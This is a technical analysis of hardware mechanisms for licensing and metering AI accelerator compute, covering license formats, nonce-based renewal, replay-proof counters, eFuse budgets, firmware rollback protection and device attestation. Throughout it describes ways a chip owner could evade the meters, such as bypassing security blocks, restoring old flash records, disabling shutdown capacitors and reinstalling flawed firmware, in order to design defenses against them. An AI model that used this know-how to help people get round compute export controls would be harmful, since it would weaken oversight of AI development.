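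This estimate covers the cryptography but not any delay it adds, which matters because accelerators in a training run spend time waiting for each other's results. Petrie and Aarne expect encryption in dedicated circuits to add almost no delay, because the chip can compute the cipher stream before the data arrives and then combine the two in one quick step. They also note that the encryption Nvidia already offers for PCIe traffic on the H100 does add delay. They don't provide measurements from a working cluster, which would settle the question.

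### Work that escapes the count

An owner who can't alter a counter might avoid it by using a part of the chip that it doesn't cover. If the meter relies on performance counters, the owner could do matrix arithmetic on units that the meter leaves out. A cycle counter would be a useful backup, since work on any unit takes cycles.

Petrie calls the same problem "execution bypass" when it affects security blocks. He proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that every path for computation or data passes through several blocks. The number of blocks on the least protected useful path is therefore more informative than the total. A chip with 10,000 blocks and one ungated route between its memory and a large group of tensor cores has a serious vulnerability.

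He argues that an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, because a chip with broken parts computes wrongly. But manufacturers routinely sell chips with some faulty cores switched off, and the rest work normally. If 10,000 blocks are spread evenly over 192 SMs, each SM has about 52, and an attacker who needs only a quarter of the chip might have to disable only a quarter of the blocks. That is still 2,500 blocks per chip, so the defense keeps some of its value. It would be stronger if designers also put blocks in the parts that all the cores share, such as the memory controllers.

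For a guarantee processor in the NIC, the uncovered area is everything that happens without using the network. Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs to each other over NVLink, so a job that fits in one rack needn't send its intermediate results through a NIC at all. For large training runs, this hardly matters. Seventy-two chips at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and 40% utilization would take

$$\frac{10^{25}}{72 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

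or eleven years, to reach the EU's threshold. Faster chips shorten this, but a developer in a hurry needs many racks, which have to exchange data. A license that limits each chip's work is another matter, because a chip can use up any amount of work without leaving the rack.

A second network route would be a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne point out that the trays in these racks have PCIe slots for storage drives, and that some may be empty and could hold a guarantee processor. An owner might instead put an ordinary network card in such a slot and send traffic around the interlock, so the enclosure has to block spare connections as well as protect the processor.

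### Which design to prefer

Ansari considers adapted performance counters the cheapest of these designs to build and the weakest against an adversary. He suggests using them first, for domestic regulation with cooperative cloud providers, and using guarantee processors in sealed enclosures for international verification, where more is at stake. He credits security blocks with redundancy but leaves them out of this plan because they are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

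Of these designs, only performance counters might reach chips already in use through a firmware update alone. According to Petrie's firmware paper, this requires chips that verify their firmware, reject older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. A replacement NIC could also be added to existing servers, though Petrie and Aarne warn that attackers may find added parts easier to detach from the accelerator. Security blocks have to be built into the chip, which means waiting years for a new generation.

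Ansari's proposal to use guarantee processors for international verification is harder to justify, because he treats them as an alternative to performance counters, which they may need for the local count. If they do, both of his steps require counters that the owner can't manipulate. The processor's real advantage is that it's easier to audit. It can be small and open-source, so rival governments could inspect the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Performance counters are part of a proprietary chip. An auditor could test them by running a job with a known number of operations, but that wouldn't rule out firmware that counts differently at other times. Publishing the design of one security block is easy, but proving that no path avoids the blocks means examining the layout of the whole chip, which its maker will want to keep secret.

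Ansari's objection to security blocks isn't decisive either, since Petrie suggests adding an enclosure as a further layer of defense. Blocks seem the best of these designs for stopping stolen chips, which doesn't require an accurate total. Their redundancy protects against someone altering circuits one at a time, but if all the blocks share a logical flaw, a single attack defeats them all. Petrie would therefore mix several block designs with different cryptography on each chip.

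The other designs concentrate the risk. One flaw in the metering firmware could unlock every chip that runs it, and Ansari calls the guarantee processor a single point of failure. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose using three processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them, and following the majority. They admit that adding processors also increases the chance that a compromised one will sabotage legitimate work.

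Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The closest thing to an exception is a flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention. It takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator.

Related experiments deal with measurement rather than licensing. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes validating GPU programs by comparing their side-channel signals with those from a trusted run. Earlier researchers had used performance counters for this method. *Gabriel Kulp*, a mentor's page from the research training program MATS, describes a data-center GPU with an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. Researchers can read these sensors from the same notebook that runs the AI workload and compare the readings with the performance counters. The same equipment could show how inaccurate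 the counter readings become when someone writes a program to distort them.

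## How a license is issued, checked and spent

Wherever the counter sits, it counts down from an allowance set by a license. Petrie has designed two ways to deliver that allowance. In his 2024 firmware design, the authorizer issues numbered licenses, which the owner can keep on file until the chip needs them. This suits an isolated data center better than his 2025 off-switch design, in which the chip first generates a random number and the authorizer signs a license for that number alone. The 2025 design makes old licenses useless without requiring the chip to keep a record of them.

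### What the license contains

The 2024 license consists of a device ID, a license ID (a serial number), an allowance, and the authorizer's signature over these three. Other proposals include different information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would state the allowance in FLOP and let the authorizer also limit a license by time. In *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a scheme for controlling AI agents, the license names a model, a policy, a period of validity and a budget. Petrie and colleagues suggest licenses that approve one particular training run. Licenses tied to a model or training run require the chip to do more than count cycles. To enforce a license for one model, for instance, the chip must be able to tell which model it is running.

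Compute licenses have commercial precedents. CNAS compares them to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software, and O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock certain chip functions.

CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew the license. Petrie would not let manufacturers make the decision, because they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. Petrie does think manufacturers could deliver the signed licenses from their existing servers.

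### Numbered licenses

Once secure boot has finished, a chip with Petrie's firmware does the following:

1. It looks in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a license.
2. It makes four checks. The device ID must match its own. The license ID must be larger than any it has used before. The allowance must be a reasonable number, for instance not a negative one. The signature must fit both the message and the authorizer's public key, which is part of the firmware.
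3. If no license passes, it sends an error message asking for more and refuses to compute.
4. If a license passes, it records the license ID in secure memory.
5. It adds the allowance to its meter.
6. It works normally, subtracting clock cycles as it goes.
7. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and returns to step 1.

The signature check stops an owner from forging a license or editing a genuine one, and the device ID check stops them from copying one license to thousands of chips.

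The license ID check stops reuse. Because the numbers only go up, the chip has to remember only the highest one. However, licenses work only in order, so an owner who loads number 12 before number 11 can no longer use number 11. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any ID *lower* than the last one used, which, taken literally, would let an owner reload the latest license forever. Petrie's rule prevents this by requiring the new ID to be larger.

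The check on the allowance guards against mistakes by the authorizer, the only party that can set it. If an authorizer accidentally signed an allowance of −1, and the firmware read it as an unsigned 64-bit number, the chip would get about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ cycles, enough to run for 292 years at two billion cycles a second.

The chip records the license before crediting it, so an owner who interrupts the process loses a license instead of getting a free one. In the simplest version, switching the chip off also erases the rest of the current allowance.

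### Licenses on request

In Petrie's off-switch design, each security block has to ask before it gets a license:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it will use only once.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, and the owner passes them to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for each nonce.
4. The owner returns the licenses, and the chip passes each one to the right block.
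5. The block verifies that the license is genuine and matches its nonce, then raises its allowance.

Petrie had already sketched a version with one request per chip in 2024, as a fallback for chips without secure memory. The chip would create the request at startup, and the authorizer could immediately sign requests from chips it had approved in advance.

The nonce serves the purpose of both ID numbers. An old license will almost certainly never work again, because the block is so unlikely to repeat a nonce, and a block on any other chip will require a different one. But the authorizer can't tell from a random number which chip generated it. The owner of a licensed data center could submit nonces from a smuggled chip, so each request also needs proof of which chip it came from.

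To estimate the chance of a repeated nonce, Petrie assumes $10^3$ blocks on each of $10^6$ chips, with two licenses a day for five years. That gives

$$10^3 \times 10^6 \times 2 \times 5 \times 365 = 3.65 \times 10^{12}$$

licenses. He prints $36 \times 10^{12}$, which would be right for $10^4$ blocks per chip. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old license is about $10^{-26}$ with his stated inputs and $10^{-25}$ with ten times as many blocks.

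The slip makes no practical difference. Even if an attacker controlled all $10^{10}$ blocks in the larger case and made each draw a new nonce every second for five years, the chance that any nonce would match one of the $3.65 \times 10^{13}$ old licenses would be about one in six million.

A faulty random number generator is a much more serious risk. If a flaw or an attacker's interference meant that only 20 of the 128 bits varied, the block would have about a million possible nonces. An owner who had saved two licenses a day for five years would hold 3,650, and roughly one new nonce in 290 would match one of those licenses. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block, so that an attacker would have to bias them all.

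### Connections, memory and outgoing data

| | Numbered licenses | Licenses on request |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizer needs from the site | Device ID, once | A new nonce for every license |
| Chip must remember without power | Highest license ID used | Nothing |
| After a power cut | Chip loads the next stored license | Chip waits for the authorizer |
| Outgoing data per renewal | None | 16 bytes per nonce |

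For chips without a network link, an owner can carry licenses in on a storage device. Under the request method he can carry the nonces out the same way, but he has to do this for every renewal and after every power cut, because each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip switches on. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. Long licenses don't help if a storm takes out both the power and the network, because when the power returns, every chip will need a new license that the owner can't yet request. A data center with numbered licenses on file could restart immediately.

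A chip with 10,000 blocks sends out 160 kilobytes at each renewal, so 10,000 such chips send out 1.6 gigabytes. Encrypted data looks like random numbers, so an operator couldn't tell whether somebody had tampered with the chips to make them send secrets instead. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. At two renewals a day, tampered chips could send out all of the weights in about nine weeks.

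Petrie describes a variant that would solve this problem, although he proposes it because random number generators are hard to verify. The block builds each nonce from a permanent block ID and a count of the licenses it has used. An operator could predict each nonce and confirm that it contained nothing else. The authorizer could also predict the nonces and sign licenses in advance. The licenses are then essentially numbered for each block, and the block again needs memory that survives a power cut.

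### How much work one license should allow

O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a license should be. A small license lets the authorizer stop a chip quickly by refusing to renew, but the owner has to renew it often. The table shows the trade-off for 100,000 chips running continuously at two billion cycles a second.

| Cycles per license | Time until it runs out | Licenses per year |
|---|---|---|
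| $10^{14}$ | 14 hours | 63 million |
| $10^{15}$ | 5.8 days | 6.3 million |
| $10^{16}$ | 58 days | 630,000 |
| $10^{17}$ | 19 months | 63,000 |

A computer can easily sign licenses at any of these sizes, since 63 million a year is only two a second. People couldn't review that many applications, so the authorizer would have to approve owners occasionally and let software sign the licenses in between. A chip's limited space for recording used licenses may also rule out very small licenses.

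Security blocks need far more signatures. With Petrie's inputs, a million chips would need about 23,000 a second, and 10,000 blocks per chip would raise this to 230,000. The authorizer could probably reduce the load by signing one hash that covers many nonces, but each block would then need extra data and circuitry to check that the hash covers its nonce.

Licenses of a few days seem a sensible default. An authorizer could vary the allowance by owner, giving a hospital's computing center two months and a buyer in a smuggling hub one day. But short licenses don't let the authorizer withdraw permission quickly if owners can save them up, because a chip with fifty small licenses can run as long as a chip with one large one.

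### Stockpiling

An owner who expects the authorizer to stop issuing licenses has a reason to stockpile them. To counter this, Petrie proposes proof of use. Before issuing more licenses, the authorizer asks for a signed statement from the chip showing that it has used the earlier ones.

With numbered licenses, the authorizer can calculate the owner's reserve by subtraction. If the chip's statement shows 40 as the last ID used and the authorizer has issued licenses up to number 43, the owner has three in reserve. An authorizer who never allowed a reserve of more than three would know that the chip could run for at most 23 days after a refusal, counting a license it had just begun. The owner gains nothing by sending an old statement, because it would show a lower number and make his reserve look larger. But he has to send the statement out of the building, so numbered licenses lose part of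 their advantage for isolated sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a related arrangement in which chips produce certificates that account for their work. A chip could count its certificates and report the total in a signed message. An owner could hide some of the work by resending an old message with a lower count, so the message has to include a fresh nonce from the inspector. Chips could also lose some of their functions if they didn't receive confirmation in time that their certificates had arrived. The confirmation would then serve as the next license, which an owner could get only by submitting certificates.

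Another remedy is an end date. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a real-time clock, set to the actual date, so that the chip can refuse to activate a license after its end date. In Petrie's procedure, a chip loads a new license only when it starts up or its current license runs out, so it could run past the end date on at most one license. End dates require no outgoing data, but they do require a clock that keeps running while the chip is switched off. The clock therefore needs a battery, and both need protection from the owner. An owner who could make the clock run at half speed could make a thirty-day license last sixty days.

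Licenses issued on request are harder to stockpile as files, since each one must match a nonce that a block has already generated. But a block adds every new license to its allowance, so an owner could keep requesting licenses and build up a reserve on the chip. A maximum allowance for each block would prevent this. A power cut would also erase the whole reserve.

### Protecting the authorizer's keys

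Someone who stole the authorizer's private key could get past all of these checks. An attacker could also destroy the key, and if no copy is left, every chip that depends on it will stop permanently when its last license runs out.

Petrie would keep the keys in hardware security modules, hardened devices that hold a private key and do the signing internally, so the key never has to leave. They make theft harder, but an intruder who took over the computer that sends licenses to the module might get it to sign whatever he wanted. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places in case the keys are destroyed, though each backup must also be guarded.

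Requiring several signatures makes theft harder and can protect against lost keys. Under a "$k$-of-$n$" rule, where any $k$ of $n$ parties can approve a license, the parties can still issue licenses after losing up to $n-k$ keys. The chip can check the signatures one by one, or the parties can use a threshold signature scheme, in which $k$ of them jointly produce a single signature that the chip checks against one public key.

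Suppose each of five parties has a 5% chance of having its key stolen during the life of the system and, separately, a 5% chance of losing it permanently.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can issue licenses | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

With a single party and a single key, both chances would be 5%, so 3-of-5 makes each about forty times lower. This comparison assumes the thefts and losses are independent. If all five parties bought the same model of security module, one flaw in it could expose every key.

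Petrie and colleagues consider licenses that need a signature from any, most or all of a group of governments. If any one signature is enough, no single government can shut an owner down, but each can license whatever chips it likes. They also point out that governments may want to prove to each other that nobody has licensed a particular chip, which is harder than proving that somebody has. A 3-of-5 rule makes it easier to prove that no license exists. Every license needs signatures from three of the five governments, so any three governments must include at least one that signed it. If three honest governments keep complete records and find no license for the chip, none exists, unless someone has stolen and used their keys.

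In the firmware design, someone could bypass the governments that jointly sign licenses, because the chip's manufacturer signs the firmware that checks them. A dishonest employee, or a thief with the manufacturer's signing key, could sign firmware that accepts other licenses or needs none. Governments that wanted joint control of the chips would therefore also need joint control of firmware updates. The off-switch design avoids this problem by wiring the public key into the circuit. But that key can't be replaced if someone steals the matching private key, so Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips.

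### Blocks that use other cryptography

Petrie wants a mix of security blocks partly because most public-key signature methods in use today would be vulnerable to a sufficiently powerful quantum computer, and because governments may know of weaknesses they haven't published. Some blocks would use newer signature methods designed to resist quantum computers.

Others would use AES, with a 256-bit key that the block shares with the authorizer. The block sends a nonce, and the authorizer uses the shared key to compute a reply that the block can check. An attacker may be able to extract the key from the chip, so Petrie would give every block its own key. The authorizer would have to store all of these keys, which would take 320 gigabytes for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each. Anyone who copied the list could issue licenses.

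Petrie also sketches a block that uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and the authorizer has a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid license consists of those 50 bits. After about 100 licenses, an owner would know at most half the secret. For a typical new nonce, the owner would then have to guess 25 bits. With a delay of one second per guess, trying all $2^{25}$ combinations would take about a year.

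That estimate is too optimistic if the owner can ask for a new nonce whenever he likes. On Petrie's figures, about one nonce in 2,100 would pick out at least 37 bits that the owner already knew. At one nonce a second, he would find such a nonce in about 36 minutes. Guessing the other 13 bits would take at most $2^{13}$ seconds, a little over two hours. If the block switched to a new nonce after every wrong guess, the attack would take about six weeks. A larger secret or a strict limit on new nonces would help.

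Variety also protects against ordinary design errors. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) reports a defect in a circuit for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature method. The circuit had passed all the standard tests, which compare its outputs with known answers. The project then added randomized tests against a trusted reference, and the deployed version passed all 779,945 checks. That circuit creates signatures, which is harder than checking them, but a similar error in a security block would appear in every copy.

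Using several designs makes the authorizer's work harder. A chip with four kinds of block needs four kinds of license, and if the authorizer lost the keys for any one of them, the chip would stop.

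## Keeping the count when the power goes off

With numbered licenses, an owner who could erase the chip's record of the highest number it has used could reuse one license forever. The chip therefore has to keep that number through a power cut, and it may also save its remaining allowance.

The chip could store these numbers in flash, the rewritable memory in phones and memory cards, which keeps its contents without power. It could sign each record with its device key so that nobody could edit it. But an owner with access to the flash could copy the record and put the copy back later. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this replay attack with a protected program that keeps a bank balance. The balance starts at 300, and the attacker sends away 100 and then 200, which leaves nothing. He then restarts the program and gives it the record from the beginning. The program accepts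 the old record because it is genuine, and he sends another 100.

To regain used cycles, the owner of a licensed chip could copy the usage record just after loading a license for $10^{15}$ cycles, run the chip for almost six days, switch it off, and restore the copy. A signature on the record would not prevent this, because it proves who wrote the record but not that the record is the latest one.

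The chip therefore needs at least one value that the owner can't set back. A monotonic counter can only go up, and it keeps its value without power. Each time the chip saves a record, it raises the counter and includes the new value in the record. When it starts, it compares the two and rejects a record with an old value. As Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, point out, this detects a stale record but can't recover the right one. Detection is enough for a license meter, since the chip can set its allowance to zero and ask for a new license. (Petrie's off-switch design avoids stored state by using a fresh nonce for each license.)

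### What to save, and when

Petrie's simplest firmware discards the remaining allowance when the chip loses power, so a dishonest owner gains nothing by switching it off. An honest owner whose power fails at a random moment loses half a license on average, or 2.9 days of Petrie's example license. One power cut across 10,000 chips would erase about 694,000 chip-hours of allowance. The owner would lose only permission to compute, which the authorizer could replace, but the authorizer's records would then show more licensed work than the chips had done.

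Saving the allowance avoids most of this loss, but the chip can't write to flash after every operation. O'Gara and colleagues note that flash is slow to write and wears out, and suggest saving at regular intervals, such as once an hour. Over five years that comes to

$$5 \times 365 \times 24 = 43{,}800 \text{ writes}.$$

If one page of flash survives 10,000 rewrites, saving the count to it every hour wears it out in 14 months, so the chip would have to spread the writes over at least five pages.

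If the chip saves its count once an hour and restores the last saved value when power returns, an owner could run it for 59 minutes, cut the power just before the next save, and start again with the same allowance. Software for large training jobs already saves its progress regularly, so an owner willing to restart 24 times a day could use the chip almost without limit.

O'Gara and colleagues mention rounding the usage count up by a fixed amount at each boot. To close the loophole, that amount has to cover the whole hour, and the chip has to save the rounded count before it does any work. Otherwise the owner could restart repeatedly and pay for the same hour each time. Charging for each hour in advance has the same effect and is easier to reason about. An honest owner then loses 30 minutes on average at each power cut, or about 5,000 chip-hours across 10,000 chips. More generally, if the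 chip saves at intervals of $\Delta$ over a service life $T$,

$$\text{average loss per power cut} = \frac{\Delta}{2}, \qquad \text{regular writes} = \frac{T}{\Delta}.$$

Saving twice as often halves the loss and doubles the wear.

A capacitor, which stores a small electric charge, can reduce both the loss at shutdown and the number of writes to flash. The chip keeps the running count in SRAM, a fast memory that loses its contents without power. When the supply fails, the capacitor powers the circuits long enough to copy the count into flash. An honest owner loses almost nothing, and the chip writes to flash only when it shuts down. But if a dishonest owner disables the capacitor, the count returns to its value at the last successful shutdown, and his use since then goes uncounted. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest combining the capacitor with hourly saves. The chip should also count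 a full hour of use whenever it finds no sign of a clean shutdown, so that the owner gains nothing by disabling the capacitor.

| Method | Honest owner's average loss per power cut | Dishonest owner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the allowance | Half a license | None |
| Save hourly, restore as saved | None | Up to an hour per restart, without limit |
| Save hourly, charge in advance | 30 minutes | None |
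| Capacitor alone | Almost none | None, or unlimited if he disables it |
| Capacitor, hourly saves, full charge after an unclean shutdown | Almost none | None |

Existing security chips also err on the side of overcounting. Microchip's *Counter Command* describes a counter that never loses counts when the power fails but may jump by more than one. It stops at 2,097,151, which would last 239 years if it saved every hour but only four years if it saved every minute. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers, offers an "orderly" counter that reduces wear. According to the reference code in Android's *NV Increment*, this counter forces a permanent write only when it rolls over a set limit. After an unexpected power cut, it has to skip past every value it might have reached.

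If the counter and the saved record are in separate memories, the chip can't update both at once, and the owner may choose when the power fails. If the chip saves a new record first and loses power before raising the counter, the previous record, with its larger allowance, still matches the counter. If the chip raises the counter first and loses power before saving the new record, no record matches and the allowance is lost. Liu and colleagues find both orders in earlier systems. A license meter should raise the counter first, because the authorizer can replace a lost allowance but can't undo work the chip has already done. An honest owner is unlikely to lose an allowance this way. Liu and colleagues put a TPM counter update at about 97 milliseconds, so with one update an hour, a random power cut has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of landing in that gap.

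O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping a chip's lifetime total of operations in a monotonic counter, instead of storing a balance that goes up and down. Each license could then set a ceiling on the total, such as "up to $5 \times 10^{15}$ cycles since manufacture". Loading the same license again would do nothing, so the chip wouldn't need a list of used licenses. It would still need to save the total regularly and count each interval's operations in advance.

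### The fuse budget

Many chips have eFuses, tiny connections that the chip can burn through but never repair, so each one stores a bit that can change only once. An ordinary binary counter won't work on fuses, because going from 1 (binary 01) to 2 (binary 10) would require restoring a burned bit. The chip therefore has to burn one fuse for each increment and count the burned ones. This limits a hundred fuses to a count of 100, far below the roughly $10^{30}$ that a hundred rewritable bits can reach.

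Petrie suggests using spare fuses to record license numbers, since chips may already rely on the same kind of counter for their firmware. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. Daily licenses for five years would need $5 \times 365 = 1{,}825$ of them. With $N$ spare fuses, each license has to last

$$\frac{1{,}825}{N} \text{ days}.$$

| Spare fuses | License length needed for five years | Average loss at a power cut |
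|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days | 91 days |
| 100 | 18 days | 9 days |
| 500 | 3.7 days | 1.8 days |
| 1,825 | 1 day | 12 hours |

These figures assume the power never fails. A chip that discards its allowance at power-off burns another fuse at the next start. With 100 fuses, 18-day licenses and one power cut a month, the chip would use two licenses a month and run out of fuses after 50 months. It could then never accept another license, even though its owner had broken no rule. Skipping a license number would also waste a fuse, because the count of burned fuses has to match the number on the license.

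An 18-day license is probably still short enough for export control, but a six-month license is probably too long. A chip with ten fuses and six-month licenses could also run out of fuses in two or three years if it lost power a few times a year. With only ten spare fuses, the chip would need either some other secure memory or licenses issued on request. O'Gara and colleagues likewise consider fuses practical only for values that stay small and rarely change, such as the number of licenses activated.

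A designer could combine fuses with flash. The fuses would record each new license, and the flash would hold the remaining allowance, so that an ordinary power cut wouldn't use up a fuse. But the flash would need protection too. If the owner could restore an old copy of its contents, he could keep refilling the current license and would have no reason to load a new one, which would burn the next fuse.

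### Old firmware with a valid signature

Firmware has the same problem as a saved allowance. Secure boot accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, but versions released before licensing was added have that signature too. An owner who could reinstall one of them could run the chip without a license.

Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum firmware version number that can only rise. When the chip starts, it checks both the signature and the version, and refuses firmware below the minimum. The manufacturer can set the minimum at the factory on new chips. On chips already sold, the owner has to raise it after installing the new firmware, because the old version stays usable until the minimum rises. Petrie wants regulators to confirm through attestation that the owner has raised it.

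The version number has to be in the signed part of the firmware file, or an owner could give old firmware a new number. Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a security counter separate from the ordinary version number. This suits a chip with few fuses, because only releases that close a security hole need to raise the counter. If the firmware and the licenses share 100 fuses and the manufacturer raises the minimum counter value 20 times in five years, 80 are left for licenses, and each license has to last 23 days instead of 18.

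Rollback protection can't stop a chip from accepting a flawed release until the chip's minimum version is raised above that release. Suppose a chip's minimum is 5, and release 6 has a bug that lets the chip run without a license. The manufacturer fixes the bug in release 7 and tells owners to raise the minimum to 7. Chips with the new minimum will refuse release 6, but a chip whose minimum is still 5 will accept it, because the signature is genuine, the number is high enough, and the chip can't detect the flaw. Its owner can install release 6 on purpose and never update again.

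The authorizer could refuse licenses to any chip whose attestation shows an old minimum. That would work against a bug that only makes the meter count too slowly, since the owner would eventually need another license, but not against a bug that removes the need for licenses. Petrie's remedy is to test every release thoroughly before signing it. However, one missed bug of the second kind would free every chip whose minimum was still low enough from licensing, and smugglers could keep a stock of such chips.

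### Counters in trusted processors

Cloud computing researchers have studied how to protect saved state for years, because customers want to run programs on machines whose operators they don't fully trust. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The enclave can encrypt its data and store it on an ordinary disk, but the operator can later give the enclave an older copy.

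Intel's early answer was a monotonic counter service. According to Cen and Zhang in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, the counters relied on replay-protected storage in a management controller separate from the main processor. One intended use, a media license that allows a limited number of playbacks, closely resembles an offline license. Cen and Zhang also warn that if the service finds its counter database corrupted, it starts a new one and all existing counters disappear. A program has to treat a missing counter as an error, because reading it as zero would give the user a fresh allowance.

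Matetic and colleagues tested the service and found that an increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and a read took 60 to 140. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports a similar speed of 13 increments a second, which is far too slow for a busy database. Matetic and colleagues also found that the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. That would take three days at one write every 250 milliseconds, two years at one a minute, and 120 years for a license meter that saves once an hour.

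More seriously for licensing, anyone could delete all the counters by reinstalling Intel's software or removing the battery that powers the computer's basic settings. The owner of a licensed chip could do either, so a license meter would have to stay locked after such a reset until the authorizer had checked it.

Matetic and colleagues proposed replacing the local counter with a group of machines that remember one another's counts. When an enclave on one machine changes its state, it sends its new counter value to enclaves on the others and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it asks them for the latest value and compares that with its saved record. The group needs

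$$n = f + 2u + 1$$

machines to tolerate $f$ compromised ones and $u$ that don't respond. With one of each, that means four machines, and three have to confirm every update. Any two sets of three share at least two machines, so at least one honest machine that saw the latest update will take part in the recovery. Updates took only 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, and the machines don't wear out any flash by counting.

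This protection fails only if someone resets every participating machine to its initial state. The guarantee is strong when the machines have different owners, but one company may own every chip in a data center and can switch them all off together. *Trust Management as a Service* also describes ROTE's protection as less robust than the platform's own counters. For licensed chips, at least some of the machines would have to be outside the owner's control. Each restart would then need a connection to those machines, so an isolated site would lose the main advantage of an offline license.

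A reliable counter doesn't prevent cloning, in which an operator runs two copies of the same program at once. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 proposals built on SGX and found about 20% of them vulnerable, including some with monotonic counters. A meter fixed in a chip's circuitry is hard to clone. But if a designer moved the license software to an enclave on the host computer, two copies might each use the same allowance before either one updated the counter.

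Intel has since withdrawn the counter service from much of its range. According to Intel's support page *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, last reviewed in August 2021, it removed the service from Linux starting with version 2.9 of its development kit. Intel also says that enclaves on server hardware don't have the service, though it was still available on Windows 10 then, and that some cloud providers use TPMs for counters instead. *CRISP* (2024) uses another kind of hardware counter, in a replay-protected section of the storage in many small devices.

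Liu and colleagues sort the newer methods for groups of machines into families. Some still use trusted counters. In others, a restarted machine recovers its data from its neighbors' memory, or the group adds enough machines to tolerate a few with old data. A restarted machine can also discard its past and join as a new member. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) presents a recovery method that needs neither permanent storage nor trusted counters. All the methods without a trusted counter rely on other machines, so they share ROTE's weakness when one owner controls the whole group. Liu and colleagues' system keeps a trusted counter for small, rarely changed data and recovers the rest from other machines. A license number is also small and rarely changes, so a slow hardware counter suits it.

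### Secure storage on current AI chips

Public information about secure memory on AI chips is scarce. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100, lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has secure non-volatile memory, since the minimum firmware version has to be stored somewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that the product can store a number that rarely changes. Petrie couldn't determine how much space was left for used licenses, and the license-metering firmware would also need permission to write to that memory while the chip is in use.

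According to the brief, a "CEC device" authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start. If the minimum firmware version is stored in that device and not in the GPU, a license counter kept in the device would need a protected connection to the GPU. Otherwise, an owner might interfere with the messages between them.

O'Gara and colleagues think the configuration memory in ordinary chip designs nearly meets the requirements, but that a license meter would need stricter security and more frequent rewriting. They suggest putting standard flash inside a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, so that an attacker couldn't easily disrupt a write by disturbing the voltage. A battery inside the enclosure could preserve a count in SRAM through reboots and shipping without wearing out flash. If the battery ran down, the chip would have to start with no allowance and reject its old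 licenses.

A manufacturer could fairly easily answer the remaining questions about an existing chip by stating how many fuses are free, whether any secure memory is rewritable, and which of the chip's processors can write to it. Petrie's firmware could use daily licenses if the chip had 2,000 free fuses or a few pages of protected flash, but each license would have to last three months if it had only 20 fuses.

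## Proving which chip is asking for a license

Even a chip that keeps a perfect record of its licenses has to prove to the authorizer which chip it is. It can do this by signing each request with its device key, as long as the key stays inside the chip. A serial number isn't enough, because anyone who has seen it can repeat it. The owner of a smuggled chip could pass it off as a licensed one by sending the licensed chip's serial number.

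### Device keys, registries and certificates

The chip can generate the key pair itself and release only the public key. O'Gara and colleagues describe this arrangement, and would ideally use a dedicated security module, a small separate circuit for signing and encryption. Alternatively, factory equipment can generate the pair and write the private key into the chip. This suits a chip without a good random number generator, but a factory employee could keep copies of the private keys and impersonate those chips.

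The manufacturer lists each chip's public key in a registry beside the chip's serial number. To check a chip, the authorizer sends it a nonce. The chip signs the nonce together with its message, such as a license request, and the authorizer checks the signature against the public key listed for that serial number.

A certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, lets someone check a chip without having the whole registry. The manufacturer usually signs through a chain of authorities so its most valuable key can stay locked away. For one of its switches, Nvidia describes a root authority that certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies a factory authority, which certifies the device.

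For licensing, the registry seems the safer check. Someone who stole a factory authority's key could create valid certificates for any number of chips that don't exist. A complete registry would not list those chips, and an auditor could compare the number of registered keys with the number of chips the factory had shipped.

### Attestation on Nvidia's data-center GPUs

Nvidia already gives its data-center GPUs device keys for "confidential computing", which protects a customer's data from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 and keeps the public key to make the GPU's certificate. Before using the GPU, a customer's program requests an attestation report, a signed set of measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings.

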